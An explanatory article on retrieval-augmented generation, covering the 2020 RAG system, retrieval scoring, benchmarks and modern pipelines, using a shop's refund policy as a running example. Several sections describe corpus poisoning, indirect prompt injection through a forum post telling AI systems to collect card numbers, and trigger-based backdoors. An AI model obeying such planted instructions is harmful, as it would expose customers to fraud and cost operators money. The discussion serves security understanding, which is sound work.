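# Retrieval-augmented generation and its unsolved problems of outdated context and injection through retrieved sources

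## Why language models look things up, and the two problems that remain

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text that matches a question and gives that text to a language model, which uses it to write the answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) found 4,721 records on the subject in five databases, including duplicates, and reviewed the 128 studies that passed a citation threshold and two rounds of screening. The method still has two problems. The search can return documents that are no longer correct, and it can return documents that someone planted.

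Language models need the search because what they learn in training becomes outdated and is incomplete. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Researchers call the knowledge stored in these weights, which the model can use without looking anything up, parametric memory. The developer has to stop collecting text at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and the weights do not change after training ends. A model with a March cutoff has no information about a law that parliament passed in June, but it may still answer a question about that law fluently, based on the law as it stood before. Further training on newer text moves the cutoff forward, but it takes time and money, and the new weights immediately start to become outdated. A later cutoff also does not help with text that never entered the training data, such as a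 firm's internal handbook.

The gap matters most for knowledge-intensive tasks, which even a person could not reasonably do without looking something up, such as giving the dose of an unfamiliar drug. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucination, the fluent statement of falsehoods, to the limits of what a model learns in training, and they consider the danger greatest in knowledge-intensive work. Brown and colleagues list hallucinated facts and outdated world knowledge among the shortcomings that retrieval addresses. Knowledge-intensive tasks are the largest group in their review, at 27 percent of the studies.

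### A refund question, from store to answer

Suppose an online shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 September. In October, a customer asks the shop's support assistant how long she has to return a coat she bought in September. The model behind the assistant finished training in the spring, so its weights contain the 60-day rule at best, and more likely nothing about this shop.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from source to answer into six stages, and the first two run before she asks her question. The shop chooses the returns page, help articles, old announcements and perhaps the customer forum as its sources. Indexing software then cuts each document into passages of a few sentences or paragraphs, each of which the system stores, retrieves and shows to the model as one unit. An encoder, which is a neural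 network, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The passages and embeddings together form the document store, which Lewis and colleagues call non-parametric memory because its contents sit outside the model's weights.

In the third stage, the encoder turns the customer's question into an embedding too, and the retriever, which scores passages against a query, returns the top k passages (five, for example). Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that examines these passages more closely and reorders them. In the fourth stage, the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering: the developer's instructions (be polite, answer only from shop documents), the question, and the retrieved passages. In the fifth, the language model, called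 the generator in this role, writes the answer. The sixth stage includes delivering the answer to the customer and making any repairs needed if it is wrong.

On 1 September, an employee replaces one page, the indexing software embeds the new text, and the next customer gets an answer with the 30-day figure. The appeal is that this update requires someone to replace a page but not to retrain the model. Brown and colleagues describe the external collection as "up-to-date, non-parametric memory", but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that the collection is typically static and that people must curate it or update it at intervals to keep it current.

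### An old page, a false page and a page with an instruction

Suppose the employee put up the new returns page but forgot about a help article from 2023 that gives the 60-day rule. The article matches the customer's question so closely that it ranks in the top five, and the assistant may tell her she has 60 days. This is context staleness, where the context contains a statement that was once correct but no longer applies.

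An old passage can still be correct. The same article may give the postal address for returns, and that address may still be good. Whether a passage applies depends on its validity interval, the period during which its statement holds, rather than on when it was written. If the shop announced its new rule on 15 August, then for two weeks the newest page in the document store described a rule not yet in force. A customer who bought his coat on 20 August, under the old terms, may well have a right to the 60 days. The 2023 article is the right source for him, and an assistant that always used the newest page would answer him incorrectly.

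Injection through retrieved sources requires someone to place text where the retriever will find it, with the aim of steering an answer or an action. Suppose the shop's document store includes its customer forum. A fraudster posts there, in the tone of an official notice, that the shop now refunds any purchase within a year if the customer first pays a small handling fee to a certain account. When a customer asks about refunds, the retriever returns the post and the assistant repeats it. Planting false evidence in the document store in this way is called corpus poisoning.

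A second post contains a sentence telling any AI system that processes the page to ask customers for their card numbers, and makes no claim about refunds. This is indirect prompt injection, and the fraudster can do it without using the chat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as an attack in which malicious instructions sit in external content, such as a web page or an email, and later enter the prompt through the application's own logic.

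The false notice gives the assistant bad information but doesn't change its task, and a human clerk who trusted the forum would make the same mistake. The order to collect card numbers changes the task, and a human clerk would probably report it. One page can contain both attacks. Tran and colleagues also describe a backdoor variant, in which the planted text is retrieved only when a question contains a particular trigger, so ordinary test questions would not reveal it.

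The damage an instruction can do depends on the assistant's permissions. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the shop lets its assistant pay out refunds, an instruction in a forum post can cost the shop money even if no customer is fooled.

RAG systems also fail in ways that belong to neither problem. Brown and colleagues used one to check the data they had extracted from their studies, and they warn that such a system may invent information, which is a fault of generation, and that the retrieved passages may lack the data in question, which is a fault of search. With the 2023 article and the false notice, however, both components can work as designed, with the retriever finding text on the subject and the generator reporting what that text contains.

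### How the surveys treat the two problems

Natanzi and Tang put them side by side. Their survey of June 2026 follows language-model systems through eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and for retrieval and memory they list stale documents together with poisoned collections and prompt-like content in retrieved data. They then name three trust problems that RAG creates:

- Retrieved content has uncertain provenance. Provenance is the record of where a passage came from, who could write it and when it changed.
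- Retrieved content mixes with the developer's instructions inside the context.
- Systems often treat retrieved content as evidence even when it is stale, adversarial or outside the range of material the system can handle well.

The 2023 help article raises only the last of these, staleness. The shop wrote it, so its origin is not in doubt, and it contains no instruction. But Natanzi and Tang say little about staleness. They list freshness checks among the defences and "freshness-aware generation" among the open problems, without explaining either.

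Xu and colleagues barely cover outdated documents in their survey. They searched for work that appeared between May 2020 and April 2026 and narrowed 17,256 records to 135 studies, of which 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. Their scheme sorts each study by the security property that an attacker wants to violate. It has places for poisoning the store, manipulating retrieval, exploiting the retrieved context and extracting private knowledge, but none for outdated documents, which need not involve an attacker. The survey also excludes work on "ordinary RAG quality". However, the instructions for screening titles and abstracts admitted studies of "temporally invalid" evidence, and one defence in the survey, RAGShield, checks numerical claims across sources and across time.

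The August 2026 survey by Tran and colleagues has the same gap. It groups attacks by aim (accuracy, privacy, fairness) and mentions changing document collections only in its outlook, as one of the conditions under which researchers should test poisoning. It does cover two items close to staleness under other headings. One is a benchmark on shifts in textbook knowledge, which the survey places under conflicts between retrieved text and parametric memory. The other, placed under privacy, is a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted. This looks like a maintenance problem as much as a privacy problem, because a copy outlasted the original.

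Security made up a small part of the older and broader literature that Brown and colleagues reviewed, with five of the 128 studies, or about 4 percent. Their classification has no subject area for maintaining the document store. Their introduction presents outdated knowledge as a defect of language models and retrieval as the remedy.

These numbers measure what researchers chose to write about, so the 64 attack studies don't show that attacks cause more wrong answers than neglect does. If anything, the reverse seems more likely, since a page can become outdated without anyone doing anything, but the surveys don't count incidents, so they can't settle the question. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of the 64 attacks begin in the document store, before any retrieval, and that only four of the 56 defences act there. Outdated pages are in the document store too, so this finding bears on both problems.

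### Relevance is neither currency nor trustworthiness

Natanzi and Tang give one reason for both problems. Vector databases, the software that holds the embeddings, often optimise for similarity of meaning and carry little information about trust. What comes back can therefore be relevant and at the same time outdated, unauthorised or hostile. The definition of retrieval that Tran and colleagues write down shows why:

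$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here q is the question, 𝒟 is the store with its N documents D₁ to D_N, E is the encoder, and σ is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A document's score depends only on its text and the question. Its date and author affect the score only if the text mentions them, and even then they are treated like any other words. The 2023 article and the new returns page may be almost the same text with one number changed. Their scores will then be close, and a trivial difference in phrasing can decide which comes first.

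A system can store dates and authors next to the embeddings. Natanzi and Tang call for systems to preserve this provenance through cutting, embedding and search, where it now tends to be lost. But the two problems call for different parts of the record. A filter that admits only text by the shop's own staff removes both forum posts but keeps the 2023 article. If the filter prefers recent text instead, it ranks the article lower but lets the forum posts through, because the fraudster wrote them this morning. Looking for text that seems odd is not enough either. Xu and colleagues observe that recent poisoned passages are fluent and fit the collection around them, while many defences still search for anomalies. Such a search would also miss the old article, which is in the shop's own house style.

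Choosing sources involves a similar trade-off. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* describes fixed collections, where the operator knows the sources in advance and few people can write to them. This makes it harder to plant malicious text, but the operator has to do all the updating. An assistant that searches the open web can find newer text, including text by people the operator doesn't know. A shop might add its forum to the assistant's document store because customers discuss a rule change there before the help articles are updated. The assistant then gets some of the same newer information, with some of the same risk.

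## How the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues works

The system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name joins a retriever to a text generator and trains the two together. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and built it largely from existing parts. The retriever, Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, including Patrick Lewis, had published in April 2020. *REALM*, by Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), had already added up predictions over several retrieved passages. REALM and the DPR system both copied short answers out of passages. Lewis and colleagues added a generator that writes its own text, so one design could answer questions, compose quiz clues and judge claims.

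### Cutting Wikipedia into passages

The document store was a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018 that Karpukhin and colleagues had prepared for DPR. They kept the running text of each article and dropped the tables, lists and infoboxes (the panels of facts beside an article). They then cut the text into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words, which gave 21,015,324 passages, and put the article's title in front of each one. They also tried natural paragraphs, but fixed blocks gave better retrieval and better answers.

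Wikipedia records who changed each article, what they changed and when. The passages omit this history and contain only a title and 100 words. Splitting an article into passages can also separate a statement from its date. If one passage ends with "As of 2015" and the next begins with a population figure, the second passage contains the figure without its year.

### Matching words and matching meaning

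Most question-answering systems before 2020 searched by shared words, usually with a formula called BM25. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) are the standard reference for it, with *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) still calls it the dominant word-based ranking function in modern search. BM25 scores a document d against a query q by adding a contribution from each query word:

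$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\frac{N+1}{n_t+\tfrac12}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_t+k_1\,(1-b+b\lambda)}$$

Here t stands for each query word in turn, N is the number of documents, nₜ is how many of them contain the word, cₜ is how often the word occurs in d, and λ is the length of d divided by the average length. The constants k₁ and b are settings. The first factor is larger for rare words. In a store of 21 million passages, it is about 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them and about 13.8 for one that occurs in only 21. The second factor rises with repetition but never reaches 1. With k₁ = 0.9, the value Karpukhin and colleagues used, and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.53, two give 0.69 and ten give 0.92. The search is fast because the software keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word.

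BM25 has trouble when the question and the passage use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" In the useful passage, Sala Baker is known for portraying "the villain Sauron". Both contain the film's title, but the passage uses "villain" instead of "bad guy".

Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead. DPR uses two copies of BERT, a language model from Google that turns text into vectors. Each copy has its own parameters, but training adjusts both together. One turns a passage z into a vector d(z), and the other turns a question x into a vector q(x). Each vector has 768 numbers. (The appendix of Lewis and colleagues prints 728, apparently a slip.) The score of a passage is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Lewis and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities:

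$$p_\eta(z\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

The symbol η stands for the retriever's parameters. The proportionality sign means that the system scales the values so that they add up to 1. Each scaled value is a passage's weight, which determines how much the passage counts towards the answer. These weights are different from the weights inside a neural network. The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. If one of two passages scores 0.85 higher, it gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3.

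One network encodes the question and the other encodes the passage, so the operator can compute every passage vector in advance. This loses some detail, since one vector of fixed size has to represent the whole passage. A network that processed the question and passage together could compare them word by word, and the DPR system uses one for a handful of candidates, but it would have to run 21 million times per question to cover the whole store. *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* (2020) argues that small vectors may fail to measure word overlap precisely as documents get longer. In its test on all of English Wikipedia, only encoders with larger vectors beat BM25 once passages exceeded 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

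Karpukhin and colleagues trained the encoders on pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. Training raises the score of the right passage relative to a set of wrong ones, and the choice of wrong ones strongly affects the results. They processed 128 questions at a time and used the right passage for each question as a wrong passage for the other 127. For each question, they also added a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. With this training, the top 20 passages included one with the answer for 78.0 percent of the development questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. The figure was 63.1 percent with seven wrong passages per question, drawn from the whole training set.

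On the test questions, DPR reached 78.4 percent and BM25 reached 59.1. Training on 1,000 pairs was enough for DPR to beat BM25 on the development set. BM25 did better on only one of the five question sets, SQuAD, by 68.8 percent to 63.2. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

A passage counts as a success in these figures if it contains the answer. Similarly, where a question set supplied no passage for training, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 result that contained the answer. The encoders therefore learned to find passages that contain the expected words. Neither the training nor the test checked whether those passages were up to date.

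### Searching 21 million vectors

Comparing each question with every vector would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate search method from FAISS, an open-source library. FAISS links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one vector, moves to a neighbour that is closer to the question, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer. It examines a small fraction of the store and may occasionally miss the best passage. With this method, DPR handled 995 questions per second on one server.

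The slow part, embedding and indexing the passages, happens before the first question. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to embed the passages and another 8.5 hours to build the index, whereas an inverted index for BM25 took about 30 minutes. The index of Lewis and colleagues took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression. Adding a new page takes very little computation because the encoder only has to process that page, but changing the encoder requires embedding all 21 million passages again.

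### One passage at a time

The generator is BART-large, a network with about 400 million parameters that was pretrained to restore corrupted text. The system joins the question to each of the top k retrieved passages separately, and for each pair BART computes a probability for every possible next token.

BART therefore never reads two passages together. If one gives 60 days and the other gives 30, it cannot compare them or work out which is later. The passages meet only afterwards, when the system combines the probabilities, and Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer y under each passage and then takes the weighted sum:

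$$p_{\text{RAG-Sequence}}(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token takes the weighted sum at every token and then multiplies the results:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Token}}(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In both formulas, N is now the number of tokens in the answer, yᵢ is the token at position i, y₁:ᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ stands for BART's parameters. The formulas give the same result when the answer has one token.

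Extending the refund example shows how they differ. Suppose the shop's old page lists 60 days and a cash refund, and the new page lists 30 days and store credit. Each passage has a weight of 0.5. The answer has two tokens, one for the period and one for the form of repayment, and BART assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token the passage supports and 0.1 to the alternative. The answer "60 days, store credit" mixes the two pages. Its tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the old page, and 0.1 and 0.9 under the new page.

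$$\text{RAG-Sequence: }\;0.5\,(0.9\times0.1)+0.5\,(0.1\times0.9)=0.09$$

$$\text{RAG-Token: }\;(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1)\,(0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9)=0.25$$

RAG-Sequence gives a probability of 0.41 to each of the two answers that follow one page throughout, so an answer that mixes the pages is much less probable. RAG-Token gives all four combinations 0.25, so a policy the shop never had is as probable as its current one. BART takes account of the tokens it has already written, which in practice may favour a consistent answer. But the same passage weights apply at every token, so using the old page for the first token doesn't make the system more likely to use it for the second.

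Mixing is useful when the passages complement each other. Lewis and colleagues had the system write clues in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants guess a name from a fact about it. For "Hemingway", one retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and RAG-Token wrote a clue with both titles. Each passage had the most influence at the start of its own title, but the influence evened out across the passages after the first token or so, probably because BART could finish the titles from parametric memory. BART also completed the second title when given only the words "The Sun" and no passage.

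### How an old passage wins

Suppose the answer is a single token, 60 or 30, and the retriever gives the old passage a weight of 0.7 and the new one 0.3. Given either passage, BART assigns a probability of 0.9 to that passage's answer and 0.05 to the other.

$$p(60)=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.05=0.645$$

$$p(30)=0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.05=0.305$$

The customer gets the old answer, and a more faithful generator would not help her. If BART gave each passage's own answer a probability of 1 and the other answer 0, the old rule would win by a wider margin, 0.7 to 0.3. The weights decide the outcome, and neither they nor BM25 contain a term for a passage's date or author. Search researchers had considered using information from outside a document's text by 2009, when Robertson and Zaragoza devoted a section to relevance features of that kind.

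The old answer can score higher even when the new page ranks first. If the new page has a weight of 0.4 and three old help articles have 0.2 each, the old answer gets 0.56 and the new one 0.39. The sum counts the three articles as separate evidence, even if one is a copy of another. An attacker who plants several similar passages would benefit in the same way.

### Training on answers alone

Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of an input and the desired output, such as a question and its answer. The pairs did not indicate which passage to retrieve. Training minimises this loss:

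$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j}\log p(y_j\mid x_j)$$

The loss is small when the system gives the desired outputs high probabilities. The system retrieved five or ten passages for each training question, and training then adjusted BART and the question encoder. This stage used no passage labels, but DPR's encoders had already learned from labelled passages, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge.

Guu and colleagues worked out what a loss of this kind does to the retriever. REALM uses the same weighted sum as RAG-Sequence, and a training step changes the score of each passage in proportion to

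$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

A passage gains if it gives the desired answer a higher probability than the weighted average across all passages. In the refund example, if the training data has 30 days as the correct answer, the new passage gets r = (0.9/0.305 − 1) × 0.3, or about +0.59, and the old passage gets −0.59. Training then pushes the retriever towards the new page. But if the training answers date from when the old rule was in force, the old passage gets +0.28 and the new one −0.28. In both cases, training favours the passage that matches the recorded answer. It can make the retriever favour current pages only if the recorded answers are current, and only through differences in the pages' text.

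Lewis and colleagues kept the document encoder frozen, so training changed the vectors for questions but not those for passages. If the encoder had changed, the 21 million stored vectors would no longer have matched its output. Guu and colleagues call such an index "stale", a term that describes the vectors and not the age of the text. While training REALM on Wikipedia and news text, they rebuilt its index of about 13 million passages roughly every 500 steps. When they rebuilt it 30 times less often, the score on the development questions of Natural Questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7. Lewis and colleagues did no such rebuilding and found that their system still performed well.

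Freezing the encoder also makes the store easy to replace. Each passage's vector depends only on its text and a fixed network, so the operator can embed new pages or exchange the entire index without training anything. Lewis and colleagues tried this with copies of Wikipedia from two different years.

### Decoding

The formulas give the probability of an answer, but the system has to find the most probable one among a vast number of possible texts. The usual method, beam search, keeps a few of the best partial answers and extends each by one token at a time. This works directly for RAG-Token because its formula gives a single set of probabilities for the next token.

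RAG-Sequence has no such single set, because it sums over passages only after scoring the whole answer. The system therefore runs a separate beam search for each passage and pools the candidates. If the search for one passage misses a candidate found for another, Thorough Decoding runs BART again to compute the candidate's probability under that passage, while Fast Decoding sets it to zero to save time. If each search in the refund example had produced only its own passage's answer, Fast Decoding would have dropped both 0.05 terms, and the old answer would still have won by 0.63 to 0.27.

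For short answers, Lewis and colleagues used 50 passages and Thorough Decoding for RAG-Sequence, and 15 passages for RAG-Token. Beam search didn't improve these results, so they took the most probable token at each step. For longer outputs, they used ten passages, four beams and Fast Decoding. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence kept improving as they added passages, while RAG-Token performed best with ten.

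### Results on questions

The main test was exact match, the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer after the removal of differences such as capital letters and punctuation. On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 and RAG-Token 44.1. DPR with its copying reader had scored 41.5 and REALM 40.4. The best system without retrieval that Lewis and colleagues list is T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, at 36.6. That version had received extra training in filling in names and dates removed from Wikipedia sentences, a technique called salient span masking. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who ran the T5 experiments, give 34.8 for the same model in a later version of *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*

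RAG-Sequence thus beat a model with many times more parameters. But on the standard test set of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, it scored 56.8, below DPR's 57.9. A system called Fusion-in-Decoder broke RAG-Sequence's record on Natural Questions in the same year, scoring 51.4.

Some of the 44.5 reflects memorisation. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked how many of the test questions also occur in the training data. In a sample of 1,000 from Natural Questions, 32.5 percent had a near-duplicate there. For 63.6 percent of the whole test set, the answer appeared somewhere in the training data, even if the question did not. They then scored several systems separately on each kind of question:

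| System | All questions | Question seen in training | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART without retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

T5 scores highest of the four on questions covered in its training. The last column is closest to what an operator wants from retrieval, which is answers to questions that training did not cover. Retrieval helps a lot there, with RAG scoring more than twice as high as T5 and BART alone scoring almost nothing, but RAG still gets about three-quarters of the questions wrong.

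Exact match undercounts correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 T5 answers that exact match had marked wrong, and judged that 62 percent were in fact wrong. Of the rest, 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article they referred to. One of those questions was "who is the secretary of state for northern ireland". The reference answer was Karen Bradley, and T5 gave her predecessor, James Brokenshire.

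RAG's score has the same limitation. The benchmark has fixed reference answers, and the system searched a single copy of Wikipedia from roughly the same period. A good score doesn't show that the system can tell a current passage from an outdated one, because the test rarely required it to.

Lewis and colleagues also found that RAG correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions in Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas a system that copies its answers from the passages would get none right. They point out that a passage can contain clues without stating the answer, and BART can also draw on parametric memory. A correct answer therefore does not prove that a retrieved passage supports it.

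### Writing, checking claims and changing the retriever

Lewis and colleagues had evaluators with internet access compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by BART alone and one by RAG-Token. The evaluators judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7 percent of pairs and BART's in 7.1 percent. Both were good in 11.7 percent and both poor in 17.7 percent, and there was no majority in the remaining 20.8 percent. (The paper's text gives 17 percent for "both good", but the table column only adds up to 100 with 11.7.) RAG's clue was also more specific in 37.4 percent of pairs, against 16.8 percent for BART's. Retrieval clearly reduced false statements, though it did not eliminate them.

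Another test used questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with full-sentence answers. RAG-Sequence scored 2.6 points higher than BART on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference text. The collection includes questions whose answers aren't in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, such as "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?" Lewis and colleagues note that in such cases RAG can rely on parametric memory to produce a reasonable response, though for a question about the weather that response would be a guess.

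FEVER tests whether a system can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information to decide. RAG got 72.5 percent right, compared with 64.0 percent for BART alone and 76.8 percent for the best specialised system, which had learned from labelled evidence. When the only options were "supports" and "refutes", RAG reached 89.5 percent. The best system reached 92.2 percent, but it was given the correct evidence sentence, while RAG had to find its own evidence. For 71 percent of claims, RAG's top passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence, and for 90 percent, at least one of its top ten passages did.

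To measure how much the retriever contributed, Lewis and colleagues changed it and retrained the system. On the development questions of Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.0, but only 41.2 when the question encoder was frozen along with the document encoder, so joint training added almost three points. Karpukhin and colleagues had found the opposite with a reader that copies answers, where joint training gave 39.8 and separate training 41.5. Replacing the dense retriever with BM25 lowered RAG-Sequence's score to 31.8. On FEVER, however, BM25 scored slightly higher than the trained retriever, 75.1 to 74.5. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because FEVER claims centre on names, which word matching handles well. Dense retrieval worked better on most of their tasks, but BM25 may still work better for questions that depend on one exact name or number.

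Joint training could also go wrong. In early experiments with story writing, the retriever came to return the same passages for every input, and BART learned to ignore them, so the system performed like BART alone. The problem was milder with MS MARCO, where the system learned to fetch the same set of passages for questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval. A user who checked those passages would have found little related to the answer.

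### An editable memory

Lewis and colleagues list two advantages of storing knowledge as plain text. People can edit it, as the shop does with its returns page, and they can read it to check what the system retrieved. Lewis and colleagues also caution that Wikipedia, or any other source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias".

The dangers Lewis and colleagues discuss come from the system's output, such as spam, impersonation and misleading news. They do not consider that someone could edit the document store to change the answers. Their experiments gave them little reason to, since they used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 that nobody could alter afterwards.

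## How present systems find passages and assemble the context

The generator in the 2020 system read each passage separately, and the retriever's weights determined how much each one counted towards the answer. Most present systems paste the retrieved passages together, and a general language model reads them all at once. Its developer usually trained it without any connection to the retriever. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, put the passages in front of the question in order of rank. In the notation of the 2020 formulas, the probability of an answer is then

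$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_k,x,y_{1:i-1})$$

where z₁ to z_k are the retrieved passages. The retriever's probability has dropped out. Its scores still determine which passages the model reads and in what order, but no explicit number fixes how much each passage counts after that. Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, still gives the weighted sum as the general formula for the method, although it doesn't describe a system that pastes passages together.

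This can help the customer with the coat, because a model that reads the 60-day and 30-day pages together can compare them and, if the new page gives its starting date, may work out which rule applies to her. But the operator can no longer calculate the outcome from the passage weights. The outcome now depends on how the model learned to handle conflicting texts, and sometimes on where they appear in the input. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of agentic retrieval, that models often ignore relevant material in the middle of a long input.

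### From a document to a ranked list

According to OpenAI's documentation, its file search tool by default splits documents into passages of 800 tokens, each of which repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. Every sentence therefore appears in two passages, except near the start and end of a document. This overlap makes it less likely that a split separates a figure from its year, but it also means that most outdated sentences are stored twice.

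Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested how models perform when passages lack details about their document, such as its author and title. Each question asked about one of eleven research papers and identified it only by a cue such as the first author's surname. The system retrieved three paragraphs, and four of five models scored higher when it placed the paper's title and abstract around them. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, rose from 0.474 to 0.566, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.513 to 0.474. With only 38 questions, these differences amount to a few answers, but the result fits the explanation that a paragraph rarely names its own author.

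At question time, OpenAI's tool rewrites the question to suit the search, splits a complex question into several queries, and runs both a keyword search and an embedding search. The scores of the two searches are on different scales, so the software combines ranks instead. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide names the method, reciprocal rank fusion, and lets developers weight the two sides. In its usual form, the combined score of a passage is

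$$s(z)=\frac{w_e}{c+r_e(z)}+\frac{w_t}{c+r_t(z)}$$

where r_e and r_t are the passage's ranks in the embedding and keyword lists, w_e and w_t are the weights, and c is a constant, often 60. Suppose both weights are 1. If the shop's 2023 article comes first by embedding and second by keywords, it scores 1/61 + 1/62, or 0.03252. If the new returns page comes third and first, it scores 0.03227 and ends up just behind. Combining two measures of relevance doesn't add any information about dates.

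Keyword search remains useful. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 28 versions of a fictional company's synthetic documents, ranging from 1.7 million to 601 million tokens, with the same questions and relevant documents throughout. From the smallest version to the largest, the score of BM25, a keyword method, fell from 74.7 to 50.5, and embedding search fell from 58.1 to 29.9. The collection favoured exact matching, since the questions contained precise names, and every version included 326 documents on the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, BM25 still led on the smallest collection, by 63.9 to 51.8. However, they used a small embedding model, and a larger one might narrow the gap.

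OpenAI's tool then applies a reranker by default, with a minimum score of zero. Developers can raise that threshold to drop weakly related passages, but this may also remove useful ones. A higher threshold would not remove the 2023 article, because it is highly relevant.

### Assembling the context and citing it

OpenAI's tool adds up to 20 passages to the context by default, or about 16,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues instructed their model to answer only from the context and to say so if the context was insufficient. Such an instruction keeps the model from using outdated parametric memory, but it also directs the model to rely on whatever the search returned. In their template, only the word "CONTEXT" and a line break mark where the retrieved text begins.

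Many applications also ask for citations. Banerjee and colleagues numbered the lines of a long text and required each model to cite by number the lines that supported its answer. In one test, the answer depended on two sentences, one giving a fact about a character (such as that he is vegan) and the other a piece of general knowledge (such as that a certain dish contains fish). GPT-5 cited the first in 95.1 percent of cases and the second in 98.6 percent. GPT-4o cited the first in 71.3 percent and the second in only 20.9 percent, so a reader who checked only the lines it cited would often have missed at least one of the two sentences.

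Citations became less reliable when the second sentence contradicted general knowledge. The share of answers that were both correct and correctly cited generally fell more than the share that were correct. The contradictions were invented, but a model faces a similar conflict when a rule changes and the new page contradicts what it learned in training. Even a perfect citation only identifies the source. A link to the 2023 article shows the customer where the 60 days came from, but she still has to notice that the article is old.

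### Searching in several rounds

A single search often finds only some of the facts needed to answer a question. Banerjee and colleagues tested retrieval with questions about news that each required two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of those facts for 82 percent of questions but all of them for only 19 percent. They searched by embeddings alone, so query rewriting or an added keyword search might have done better.

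Jiang and colleagues built FLARE, an early system that searches again while it writes. The model, GPT-3.5 in their work, drafts its next sentence without looking anything up. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, FLARE keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it turns the draft into a query, either by masking the low-probability words or by having a model write a question about them. It then retrieves passages, and the model rewrites the sentence using them. Masking helps because an error in the draft can mislead the search. For example, a draft that says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania may retrieve pages about the wrong university.

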